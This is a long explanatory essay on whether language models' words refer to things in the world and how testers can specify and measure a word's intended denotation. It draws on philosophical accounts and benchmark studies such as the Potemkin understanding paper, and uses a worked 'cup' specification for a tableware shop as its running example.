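History may not be enough to determine what a word refers to, even when people use it. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, accepts that history can explain why "water" does not refer to XYZ, since there has never been any XYZ on Earth. But every sample of water people have talked about also contained oxygen, so the same history can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. One could respond that we defer to chemists, who apply "water" to pure samples of H₂O but not of oxygen. Ostertag replies that chemists use the word in more than one way. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a flask will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, but in an experiment sensitive to isotopes the same request may mean something stricter. Speakers would have to defer to the right uses, and the word's history alone doesn't determine which uses those are.

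The oxygen problem is about how the English word "water" came to mean water. A tester can take that meaning as given and ask only whether a model inherits it. Besides a chain of speakers, Kripke required that people who learn a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Ostertag agrees that a model's words could refer if models have such intentions, or if reference turns out not to need them, but he has doubts about both.

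Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that the historical account covers only a narrow class of words. A chain of use may lead back to a person or a liquid, but it is hard to find anything in the world that a chain for "democracy" could lead back to. What "here" refers to usually depends on where the speaker is, and a language model has no location in the relevant sense. As internalists, they hold that facts about a speaker's mind explain how words refer. In their view, people refer to things, but language models and the words those models produce cannot.

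They also imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences, and they think its output would obviously have no philosophical significance, however fluent. This example does little to weaken the historical account, which leads to the same conclusion because nobody had used those trails to refer to anything.

Baggio and Murphy still want to call a model's output false when it is. If "Peano" in a chatbot's biography of Peano had no connection with the man, the errors in the biography would be errors only under a reader's interpretation. They propose that a text can be about electrons even if the model that produced it cannot refer to electrons. This is enough for most testing, because it allows a model's label to be wrong about elms even if the model cannot refer to them.

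The origin of the training text is the evidence most relevant to the historical account, including who wrote the text and how they used the word. "Boot", for example, can mean part of a car in British English but means footwear in Canadian English. Names are more difficult. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed that a name in a model's output can refer to the main causal source of the information the model received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if the main source were a famous boxer, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

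Records of the training text can show that a word had the right history. Neither those records nor a sorting test can show that a program trained on the text belongs to the community that wrote it. Luke would do badly on almost any test about Peano, but he still refers to Peano when he uses the name.

### Feedback about the world

Feedback can correct a model where its training text is wrong. For example, someone who knows trees can reject the answer "that is an elm". The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that chatbots could come to share our concepts through such feedback. Søgaard attributes a similar position to a 2023 draft by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière on the "vector grounding problem".

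*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes the 2026 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, which sets two conditions for reference. A model's internal states must carry information about the world through a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given the states the function of carrying it. "Function" is used here as it is in biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. On this account, a model does not need senses of its own, but relations among words are not enough.

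Søgaard objects to drawing a line between chatbots and other language models. One of Butlin's requirements is that a system defer to experts, so that it stops applying a concept to something when it learns that experts don't. Søgaard replies that text-only training already meets this requirement if the experts include the people who wrote the text. For his main objection, he imagines a model that already handles dialogue so well that feedback changes none of its weights. The chatbot is then identical to the model before feedback, but the distinction implies that only the chatbot's words refer. Søgaard considers it absurd that, if people put both online and others copied them, only some of these identical copies would have words that refer.

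The idea that two identical models could refer to different things because of their histories may be less absurd than it sounds. Anyone who accepts the Twin Earth example already thinks that speakers who are alike internally can refer to different things. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, and only its history distinguishes it from a real one. Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition also suggests that feedback may select a state without changing it, provided that the feedback would have changed the state if the state had been faulty.

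Søgaard's example is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to settle the question by testing. Identical models will get the same results on every test of their answers or internal states, apart from chance variation. If reference depends on whether a model went through feedback, no such test can show whether its words refer.

A tester should find out what raters were able to check before concluding that their feedback helped determine what "elm" denotes. Raters who looked at the trees before judging an answer supplied information about trees, but those who judged only whether an answer sounded helpful may have rewarded confident mistakes.

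### Speakers' intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the most sceptical position in the table. They argue that words mean something on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the right kind of intentions. In one of their examples, Sita mistakes something stuck in a window for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that Sita has said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant.

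They extend the argument to unambiguous words. Any set of sounds or marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to connect an utterance with the conventions of one of them. The intention need not be conscious. Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat, and her intention consists in one of these concepts explaining what she says.

Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against language models is that the letters "bat" get the same vector whatever they mean. This is true of the word vector the model starts with, but the hidden state changes with the context, as it did for "play". Mandelkern and Linzen cite research which found that in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, the hidden states for different senses of a word formed separate clusters. A model may therefore have different hidden states for the mammal and the sports equipment.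 Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still ask what connects one cluster with mammals and the other with equipment, and they stress that training rewards a model only for predicting tokens.

Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some intention may be necessary, but think it would have to be very slight. Small children refer to things without any idea of a speech community, and it would be unfair to hold models to a higher standard. They leave open whether a model can have even a slight intention.

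A tester could look for an internal state that differs between the two senses of "bat" and check whether changing it changes what the model writes. A positive result would fit part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, in which an inner representation explains the speaker's words. It would not settle whether the state is an intention, because some people may think intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own.

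Even if models produce only meaningless text, their users have reason to test them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn true things from chatbots. They explain this by saying that readers treat the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it what they call an ersatz meaning. On this view, the parks department would supply the meaning of "elm" when it read the model's labels, but it would still want to know how many of the trees labeled "elm" were elms.

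### Referential profiles

Rhee thinks that much of this debate treats reference too simply, as a link between one word and one thing. In a geography lesson "Paris" brings to mind the capital of France, in a conversation about art it may bring to mind the Louvre, and in "Paris, Texas" it names a different place. Rhee uses the term "referential profile" for the organized set of descriptions, memories, inferences and corrections that direct people to the city. People's profiles for Paris differ, but they overlap enough for people to talk about the same city. A language model has no memories of Paris, but Rhee proposes that it may inherit part of the profile from text, spread over many of its internal numbers. Rhee would count this as a derivative form of reference.

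Rhee argues that because nobody can inspect another person's mental images, we judge from how people use the word "Paris" that they refer to the city. They distinguish Paris from similar cases, accept corrections, express the same point in other words and stay on topic. A tester could check a chatbot for each of these, for example by switching a conversation from the Louvre to Paris, Texas and back.

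But a text-only model could pass all these checks by relating words to other words, so the similar cases should include some from outside the text. For "elm", these would be actual beeches, or at least photographs of them. It is also unclear how much of a profile a word needs to refer, and no score on the checks would show where reference begins. Luke, for example, has almost no profile for Peano. Rhee accepts that a chain of use can explain reference in such cases and offers profiles mainly to explain how a model could use an inherited word appropriately.

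### When reference and sorting come apart

Søgaard allows that both structure and history can contribute to reference. He suggests that colour words get their reference more naturally through structure, and proper names through chains of use. He gives no rule for words that structure and history would link to different things, and those are the words a tester most needs to find.

Suppose a tester gives a model descriptions of 100 samples of water and 100 samples of clear alcohol, and uses a readout of its hidden states to find which ones it groups under "water". The group contains all the water samples and 30 of the alcohol samples. On the historical view, "water" in the model's answers may still refer to water, in which case applying it to those 30 samples is a mistake. Mandelkern and Linzen say that a model could be "totally incompetent" about the facts of a subject and still refer. If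 the model's own sorting fixed the referent instead, "water" would denote a wider class that included some alcohol, all 130 labels would be true, and the model could never misapply a word.

A tester should therefore report separately what "water" refers to as a word of the public language and which samples the model sorts under "water". The first finding depends on the word's history and on a philosophical view about whether models inherit it, while the second depends on the test. The 30 errors do not show that the word fails to refer to water, and a convincing argument that it does would not make the model safer to use in a laboratory. Conversely, an image classifier might put every elm and nothing else into "class 7", although no community has ever used "class 7" as a word for elms.

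Correct answers can hide a difference of this kind. Søgaard imagines two models that learn from the same text, in which "Benny slams the door" is the only example of anyone slamming a door. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on a link between slamming and doors and the other on a link between Benny and doors. The word has the same history for both models, and both answer correctly, so a tester would have to try a new sentence, such as "Anna slams the", to tell them apart.

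## Stating the intended denotation before testing

When a model groups 30 samples of alcohol under "water", a tester can call this a mistake because everyone agrees that "water" doesn't cover alcohol. Sea water, ice and weak tea are harder cases because somebody has to decide whether "water" covers them. A tester who decides after reading the model's answers can easily, without meaning to, choose the boundary that makes the model look best.

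*A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, preprint, October 2026) sets out what a tester should write down before testing. The audit's basic measurement compares what a word means for the system with what the tester has declared it should mean. The audit also covers other matters, such as how the system acquired its mechanisms.

### The comparison

An encoder, written Φ, turns words into internal states. In a language model, these are the word vectors and hidden states. A readout, written A, turns the states into meanings, such as sets of objects. The two steps together give the realized interpretation, g. For a word w,

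g(w) = A(Φ(w))

The intended interpretation, I, is the tester's own assignment of meanings to words. The discrepancy for a word is the distance d between its realized and its intended meaning:

ε(w) = d(g(w), I(w))

Suppose a kitchen contains a teacup, a coffee cup, a bowl and a vase. The tester intends "cup" to pick out the teacup and the coffee cup, but for the model it also picks out the bowl. A common measure of the overlap between two sets is intersection over union, the number of things in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Here the overlap is 2/3, so if the tester defines the discrepancy as 1 minus the overlap, the discrepancy is 1/3.

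Quigley and Maynard let a tester leave words out of the intended interpretation if they are ambiguous or outside the scope of the test. They also score single words and phrases separately, because a system that interprets "red" and "cup" correctly may still misinterpret "red cup".

Using a different standard changes a model's score without changing the model itself. In one of Quigley and Maynard's audits, the same word vectors were within tolerance for 77.9% of words when judged against people's ratings of relatedness and 54.9% when judged against ratings of similarity, although the two sets of ratings also covered different word pairs. A score therefore means little unless the tester reports the standard with it.

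### Context and type of meaning

Some words obviously depend on context. A tall child may be shorter than a short adult, and "every student" usually means every student in a particular class or school. Context also matters for ordinary nouns. When the linguist William Labov asked people to name drawings of containers, they were more likely to call a container a bowl if it had food in it, according to *Sémantique distributionnelle*, a course handout from Université Sorbonne Nouvelle.

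A narrow context makes the right answers easier to settle, but the result may not apply elsewhere. If a test states no context, each person or model that takes it has to imagine one, so the test may be less general than it seems. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh suggest that missing context may be one reason people sort borderline cases inconsistently, since everyday speech has a setting and a purpose that standard sorting experiments lack. If a model's answers change when the tester adds a detail about the setting that shouldn't affect them, the specification may be at fault, and the tester should check whether people's answers change too.

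The tester also has to choose which aspect of meaning to test. Quigley and Maynard distinguish three types:

- Extensional meaning concerns the things a word applies to.
- Inferential meaning concerns what follows from using the word.
- Social meaning concerns the commitments and entitlements that come with using it in a community.

For the word "marriage", a tester could check whether a model identifies the married couples in a register, infers the correct legal rights from "they are married", or treats a wedding vow as binding on the person who makes it. A model could pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

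For a word like "cup", the extensional type suits a model that users will rely on to pick out cups. Inferential tests are easier to run because they need only text, but a good result may be weak evidence that the model can sort cups from other things, as the example of the dictionary editor who couldn't recognize an elm showed. Some words have no obvious set of things to check against. Quigley and Maynard suggest that inferences or social norms may suit "justice" better, while a tester could assess "Sherlock Holmes" relative to the stories. "Quark" can still have an extensional standard, even though physicists observe quarks only indirectly. If the people who prepare a test cannot say what would count as an example of what a word denotes, the tester has probably chosen the wrong type.

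### Whose usage sets the standard

Stating what the tester means by "cup" is useful even though the model learned the word from people who speak the same language. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that a shared word does not guarantee a shared concept. An Aristotelian physicist and a Newtonian one could both talk about "motion", but the Aristotelian would be explaining changes of quality and the Newtonian the paths of projectiles. The paper also cites an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. This one example doesn't show how common such mismatches are, but it shows that correct labels on familiar pictures can hide them.

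Rane and colleagues think a machine needs to meet a higher standard of proof than a person. When two people talk about apples, one may think of a sweet red apple and the other of a sour green one, but both have seen, held and eaten apples, so each can reasonably assume the other means roughly the same thing. A machine lacks much of this shared experience. Rane and colleagues propose that psychologists find out what people can normally expect each other to understand by "apple", and that testers require machines to understand at least that much.

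Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, doubt that people need to share concepts in order to communicate. They describe communication as avoiding conflict, which people may manage even with quite different concepts. Their experiments compared word-vector models trained on different texts, so they provide only indirect evidence about people. But if Kabbach and Herbelot are right, a tester only needs to show that a model's concept of a cup agrees with a person's on the cases that matter for the intended use.

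Test cases need to be chosen deliberately, because a difference between the intended and actual denotation is hard to notice when it causes no conflict. Someone who tested a "wolf" classifier only on photographs of wolves in snow would not discover that it was detecting snow. A photograph of a wolf on grass or a dog in snow would reveal the mistake.

The tester can take a word's intended denotation from experts, ordinary speakers, an official body or the people who will use the model. Experts tend to be more consistent, but they may draw a boundary that users don't. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* that the US Supreme Court counted the tomato as a vegetable for tax purposes, because it held that the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words rather than botany. A model trained to sort produce for customs officers would be correct to classify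 tomatoes as vegetables, but a botanist's test would mark that answer wrong.

Testers shouldn't rely only on their own usage. Marti and colleagues found that people overestimated how many others would share their judgements of similarity between animals or politicians. If a standard reflects only the tester's habits, other competent speakers will fail the test too, so it is worth trying the test on a few of them before giving it to a model.

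### Distance, items and tolerance

For a name, the distance can be 0 if the model picks out the right object and 1 if it doesn't. For a general word such as "cup", this would treat one misclassified cup as a complete failure. The proportion of correct answers is more informative but can mislead when few of the items are cups. If 20 out of 1,000 items are cups, a model that never applies the word is right 98% of the time. The distance based on overlap would be 1, the worst possible score, because the model's set shares nothing with the intended one.

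That distance also doesn't distinguish missing real cups from counting other things as cups. With 100 real cups, a model that only misses 20 has a distance of 0.2, and so does one that finds all 100 but also counts 25 bowls as cups. A tester who cares more about one kind of mistake should report the two separately.

Other types of meaning need other distances. For social meaning, Quigley and Maynard mention the effort needed to repair a misunderstanding, but they consider such measures less settled, and mistaking A for B may take more or less effort to repair than mistaking B for A. Cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), the usual measure for vectors, is not a true metric. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, it is about 0.29 for each neighbouring pair but 1 for the outer pair, which is more than the two smaller distances combined. This cannot happen with a true metric such as the angle itself.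 A tester can still use cosine distance to describe results, but not in an argument that adds distances together.

The choice of items determines which mistakes the test can reveal. A random sample of the things a model will meet in use gives the best estimate of how often it will go wrong, but may contain few difficult cases. A set of items chosen for their similarity reveals confusions but exaggerates their frequency. *Cups and glasses* (2008) starts from the hypothesis that children first apply "cup" too widely, on the basis of one or two visible features, and learn only later that its boundary is vague. A model that applied "cup" too widely in the same way would score perfectly on a test of cups and vases, and its mistake would show only if the test included glasses. When every model scores close to the maximum, the items that the word should exclude are probably too easy.

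If the test covers many words, the tester has to combine their discrepancies. Write t for the tolerance, the largest discrepancy that the tester will accept for a word. Under a maximum, every word has to meet it:

max ε(w) ≤ t

Under a quantile, a stated fraction α of the words may exceed it:

Pr[ε(w) ≤ t] ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a tableware shop tests 20 words with a tolerance of 0.2. Nineteen have a discrepancy of 0.05, and "ovenproof" has a discrepancy of 0.6. The model fails if the shop uses the maximum discrepancy but passes if it uses a quantile with α = 0.05, because 95% of the words are within tolerance. A quantile is sensible for a large vocabulary, where one odd word would otherwise decide the result. But an error about "ovenproof" could lead a customer to put the wrong dish in the oven, so the shop should use the maximum or set a separate limit for that word.

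Quigley and Maynard say that the tolerance should depend on the consequences of error and that the tester should fix it before seeing the results. In one of their audits, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.6 would have turned the only failure among eight commands into a pass. Tolerances from different tests are hard to compare. A tolerance of 0.1 on teacups and vases may be easier to meet than one of 0.2 on teacups and mugs.

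### When the tester supplies the readout

Suppose a model's hidden states contain the width and depth of each container in a description. A tester could write a readout that assigns "cup" to every container that is about as wide as it is deep. The readout might sort the containers well, but the tester supplied the rule, and the model may never use those measurements when it writes "cup".

Quigley and Maynard count a readout that the tester supplies as part of the measuring instrument. The result then shows only that "cup" picks out certain containers if one interprets the model's states in that way. To show that the model itself interprets them this way, the tester needs evidence from the model's own mechanisms, such as its answers or, for a robot, what it picks up. In their audit, a system fails the check on where its mechanisms came from if the tester presents a supplied readout as the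 system's own.

The model's own answers avoid most of this problem, though the tester still needs a rule for replies such as "it depends". But a model may store a distinction that its answers don't express, for instance because the question was unclear. A readout supplied by the tester can find such a distinction, so it is useful as long as the report doesn't credit the model with the tester's work.

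### Agreement with the tester's assignment

Quigley and Maynard concede an objection to the whole procedure. A model that agrees with the intended interpretation may only be conforming to the analyst's assignment, and that assignment may not capture what the model's states are about.

Suppose that, for Putnam's three objects, a supplied readout gives "dog" the set {1, 2}, as the tester intends. A second tester applies the earlier permutation to both the readout and the standard, so that each now gives {3, 1}. The discrepancy is again zero, because applying the same permutation to two sets changes neither the size of their overlap nor their combined size. Both testers report a perfect score for the same hidden states, so the scores give no reason to prefer either assignment.

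Stating the assignment openly doesn't remove the objection, as Quigley and Maynard acknowledge, but it lets others examine the choice and compare it with alternatives. The objection is weaker when the readout is part of the system. A robot told to "fetch Rex" returns with object 1 or object 3 regardless of what the tester has written down. The objection also matters less to a parks department that wants the model's use of "elm" to match the department's own assignment.

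### A specification for "cup"

Labov's definition of "cup", as the Université Sorbonne Nouvelle handout reproduces it, allows for a vague boundary. It covers round containers whose ratio of width to depth is close to 1. Let r be the difference between the ratio and 1. People consistently use "cup" up to a limit r_b, and features such as a handle, a saucer or use for hot drinks raise that limit. Between r_b and a further limit r_t, usage varies, and the probability that someone says "cup" is

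(r_t − r) / (r_t − r_b)

Suppose the limits on r are 0.3 and 0.8. A container with a ratio of 1.4 has an r of 0.4, so the probability that people call it a cup is 0.8. If a handle raised the lower limit to 0.5, people would consistently call the same container a cup.

A specification for practical use may draw the boundary elsewhere. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/904* (2019), which aims to reduce plastic waste, has a category of "cups for beverages, including their covers and lids". Few people would call a lid a cup, but it makes sense to group them when the concern is litter. The directive also required the European Commission to publish guidelines with examples of covered products. Examples are useful in a semantic test too, because they settle cases that a definition leaves open.

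Suppose the tableware shop sells second-hand stock online and wants a model to tag photographs so that customers who search for "cup" find something to drink tea or coffee from. Its specification could be as follows.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Context | Empty tableware for sale in Britain; the question tells the model that the shop lists mugs separately |
| Type of meaning | Extensional: the set of stock items that are cups |
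| Whose usage | Three staff members handle each item and sort it independently, using the lists below; an item is settled if all three agree |
| Central cases | Teacups, coffee cups and espresso cups with one handle, with or without a saucer |
| Borderline cases | Tea bowls without handles, soup cups with two handles, cups that have lost their handle, and any item on which the staff disagree; the tester reports these answers but doesn't score them |
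| Exclusions | Mugs, glasses, bowls, vases, saucers on their own, egg cups, measuring cups and trophies |
| Readout | The model's own "yes" or "no" to one fixed question; any other reply counts as a mistake |
| Distance | 1 minus intersection over union for the settled items, with missed cups and wrong inclusions also reported separately |
| Items | New photographs of 80 cups, 160 exclusions (at least 100 of them mugs, glasses or bowls) and 40 borderline items |
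| Tolerance | 0.10, because staff have time to correct about one mistake for every ten cups |

The staff examine the physical items because those are what the shop sells, and a photograph may hide a second handle. The list excludes egg cups and trophies because people call them cups, but customers who want a cup for tea aren't looking for them. Mugs need an explicit rule because many people would call a mug a cup. Without the sentence about separate listings, a model that said "yes" to a mug might only be following common usage that the shop had not ruled out.

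If the model finds 76 of the 80 cups and wrongly includes four glasses, the two sets share 76 items out of a combined 84. The discrepancy is about 0.095, and the model passes. If it finds only 74 and includes the same four glasses, the discrepancy is about 0.119, and it fails.

Suppose that 40 of the exclusions are mugs and that the first model correctly said "no" to all of them. A second shop, which lists mugs as cups, scores the same answers against its own standard. The intended set now has 120 items, the overlap is still 76, and the discrepancy rises to about 0.39. Most of the apparent errors are mugs that the model left out because the first shop's question excluded them.

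## Testing with definitions, sorted cases and use

The tableware shop has written down which stock items "cup" should pick out. The simplest way to find out what the word picks out for a model is to ask the model questions, but one kind of question isn't enough. A model may define "cup" correctly and still apply the word to vases, just as the dictionary editor could define "elm" but could not find one in a wood. A tester can ask the model to define the word, sort cases, and produce and correct examples, then check whether the answers agree.

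### The procedure

The tester first asks the model what a cup is, in a separate conversation from the later questions. If the definition were visible during those questions, the test would partly measure how well the model follows a written rule. Before reading the answer, the tester lists what a correct definition must include. For "Shakespearean sonnet", the list might be fourteen lines and a particular rhyme scheme and metre.

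A good dictionary definition can still miss the intended meaning. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group that gave some common words new meanings. When the new definitions were left out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of questions about the redefined words wrong, compared with 4.2% for words that kept their usual meaning. But in a separate test of 1,244 questions that stated a new meaning, it applied that meaning 99.8% of the time.

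Asking a model to write its own definition first doesn't help much. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, answered 69.9% of the invented-vocabulary questions correctly with no definition, 96.6% with the source's definition and 70.8% with one it wrote from its own knowledge. The shop's rule about mugs is also local, so the shop should run its test with and without the rule. If the model calls mugs cups only when the rule is missing, the shop can fix this by including the rule in every question.

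For the sorting task, the tester asks the model the same yes-or-no question about each item, in random order and in a new conversation each time. Asking for a complete list instead could make the model's "cup" look narrower than it is. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of words and rules such as "contains a double letter". They scored the answers with F1, which is twice the size of the overlap between two sets divided by the sum of their sizes. As model size increased, scores for judging single words rose from 0.60 to 0.77, but scores for listing all the words that fit rose only from 0.26 to 0.48. When they let GPT-5.1 reason before answering, the gap between judging and listing fell from 0.259 to 0.008, so a tester should report whether the model could reason first.

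The unscored borderline items are still worth including. If the model's answer for tea bowls is always "no", the shop will want to know that its customers won't find them under "cup".

The tester then asks the model to produce an example. Constraints make it harder to answer from memory, as in "Describe a cup that someone could mistake for a bowl." Without them, the model can describe an ordinary white teacup, which reveals little about where it draws the boundary. In *PotARCin*, a test built on coloured-grid puzzles, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) observed that models often produced the simplest valid example. To test correction, the tester describes something that is almost a cup and asks for a small change that would make it one, or describes a cup and asks for a small change that would stop it from being one. The tester has to limit the size of the change, because otherwise the model can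 replace the whole description.

Finally, the tester shows the model its own examples in a new conversation, asks whether they are cups, and compares the model's definition with its sorting. If the definition excludes vessels for measuring but the model said "yes" to a measuring cup, at least one of the two answers is wrong. The tester can find such conflicts without an answer key.

### Minimal pairs and surface cues

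A minimal pair is two cases that differ only in a feature that decides whether the word applies. In game theory, for example, one strategy strictly dominates another if it has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. In the table, "up" strictly dominates "down", because 3 is more than 2 and 4 is more than 3.

| Player's choice | Payoff if the opponent plays left | Payoff if the opponent plays right |
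|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 | 4 |
| Down | 2 | 3 |

If the tester changes the 4 to a 3, the two strategies give the same payoff when the opponent plays right, and "up" no longer strictly dominates. The tester should also try a change that doesn't matter, such as 4 to 5, to find out whether the model changes its answer after any edit. The tester should give credit only when the model gets both members of a pair right. A model that guesses will then pass about a quarter of the pairs, and a model that always says "yes" will pass none of the pairs in which the right answer changes.

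Physical objects differ in many ways at once, so pairs of them are harder to make. The shop could photograph a teacup and a bowl of the same colour on the same table and in the same light. If most of the cups stand on saucers and most of the bowls don't, a model can score well by detecting saucers. Putting half of the cups and half of the bowls on saucers makes this cue useless. The tester can also remove the vessels from the photographs and ask the question again. If the model still does better than chance, something in the background reveals the answer.

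The right answer to a written question may repeat words from the definition. Wu and Xiao screened for this and found 180 questions in which word overlap with the definitions did not single out any option. The source's definition still raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on these questions from 61.7% to 91.1%, so such overlap can't explain most of the improvement. Their screen would not catch other cues, such as the correct option usually being the longest.

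Cases that a word should exclude are most useful when they resemble real mistakes. Beger and colleagues asked five models to judge whether solutions to 50 new puzzles were valid. The models accepted between 47% and 71% of the faulty solutions that people had made, but at most 23% of those that came from a corrupted version of the puzzle's rule. The shop could find good hard cases among items that new staff have put on the wrong shelf.

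The tester should also calculate what a model could score without looking at the cases. About 71% of the solutions in Beger and colleagues' test were invalid, and a model passed a puzzle only if it judged all five solutions correctly. A model that always answered "invalid" would have passed 16% of the new puzzles, more than the 14% that the model MiniMax M2.5 passed.

Published questions may have been in a model's training text, so a tester needs new ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changing only the surface form of questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions, lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 percentage points. Rewording could also lower accuracy by making questions harder to follow, which a tester can check by giving both versions to people.

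### The Potemkin study

The best-known test of this kind is in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), where Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked whether models can use the concepts they correctly define. They call a failure to do so a "potemkin", after Potemkin villages, façades that looked like real villages.

They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will define "haiku" wrongly and write faulty haikus, so asking for the definition is enough to reveal the mistake. To make this exact, let f(x) be 1 if someone counts the text x as valid for the concept and 0 if not, and let f* be the correct interpretation. Write F_h for the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

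if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model's interpretation may not be in F_h, in which case it could agree with f* on every question in S and still be wrong about other cases. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that tests made for people are valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a test is valid for models as long as no mistaken interpretation that a model might have can pass it. A tester can therefore improve a test by adding questions that catch models' particular mistakes.

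*Position* (2025) makes a related argument about psychological tests. Psychologists calibrate these tests on a particular group of people, which does not include language models, so a model's score does not have the usual meaning until someone validates the test for models.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave them three tasks:

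- In classification, the model said whether a case was a true instance. Literary techniques and game theory had five true and five false cases for each concept. For the biases, the researchers used 40 Reddit posts, with labels from a majority of three psychologists.
- In generation, the model produced an instance that met extra constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity".
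- In editing, the model changed a case so that it became a true or false instance, for example by filling a gap in a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after it has defined the concept correctly:

potemkin rate = 1 − accuracy after a correct definition

For classification, the researchers doubled the rate because guessing is right half the time. A rate of 1 then means the model did no better than chance.

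| Model | Classification (doubled) | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In another version of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues, the overall rate for classification is 0.44, but the figures for the seven models are the same and average 0.55. Without the doubling, the models got about 28% of the classification questions wrong, so classification, which looks like the hardest task in the table, had the fewest errors.

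The results varied widely by subject. On psychological biases, the models averaged 0.69 for classification but only about 0.16 for generation. It may be easier to invent a clear case of a bias than to find one in a Reddit post, and some of the psychologists' labels may be disputable. In game theory, Gemini-2.0 failed every generation task, although its doubled classification rate was only 0.36.

The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required up to four correct classifications as well as a correct definition. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then answered ten more questions correctly. The share counted as understanding rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications, which they describe as a modest gain. But the standard is demanding, since a model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right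 only about 39% of the time.

### Correcting for guessing

In an invented example, a tester asks a model to define 12 kitchen words, and it defines ten correctly. The tester then asks ten yes-or-no questions about each of those ten words, with equal numbers of true and false cases. Of the 100 answers, 24 are wrong, so the uncorrected error rate is 0.24.

Let e be the uncorrected rate and c the accuracy expected from guessing. The corrected rate is

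e / (1 − c) = 0.24 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.48

This is the expected result if the model knew 52 of the answers and guessed the other 48, getting half of those right. If the questions had four options each, c would be 0.25 and the corrected rate 0.32.

The correction assumes that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. If all 24 mistakes were mugs that the model called cups, it was probably applying a wider meaning of "cup" consistently, and a list of the mistakes would be more useful to the shop than the 0.48. The corrected rate also depends on the balance of true and false cases. If 80 of the 100 cases were false, a model that always said "no" would make only 20 mistakes. Its corrected rate would be 0.40, which is better than 0.48, even though it hadn't distinguished any of the cases.

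### When a model disagrees with itself

A model that misuses a word may have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or may apply the word differently from one question to the next. To distinguish these two cases, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false instances of each concept. They then asked each model, in a new query, whether its own example was an instance of the concept. The incoherence score is the share of answers that didn't match how the model had first classified the example, doubled to correct for chance. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. The overall score was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases.

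The researchers interpret this as evidence that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea, but some mismatches could have a simpler cause. In one of their examples, GPT-4o filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that it didn't rhyme. The model may have had a single representation of rhyme and failed to apply it when choosing the word.

They also had models write new questions based on MMLU, answer them and grade the answers, including some that the models had deliberately made slightly wrong. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time, which the researchers double to 0.62 to correct for guessing. They call 0.62 a lower bound on the potemkin rate, since a model may also fail to notice an accidental mistake in its own answer. That reasoning supports a lower bound of 31% on failures, but 0.62 also depends on the correction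 for guessing.

A model's agreement with itself is easier to measure than its correctness, but measuring it can't replace checking answers against a key. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. Agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.89 when models checked their own valid examples and 0.67 when they checked their own invalid ones. In a medical test, the more consistent models were also more likely to repeat mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is a correlation among ten models in one field, so it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes.

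Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar weakness. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of Wu and Xiao's invented-vocabulary questions wrong. When they asked it those questions ten more times each, it gave the same wrong answer every time on 93 of them.

### Criticism and newer models

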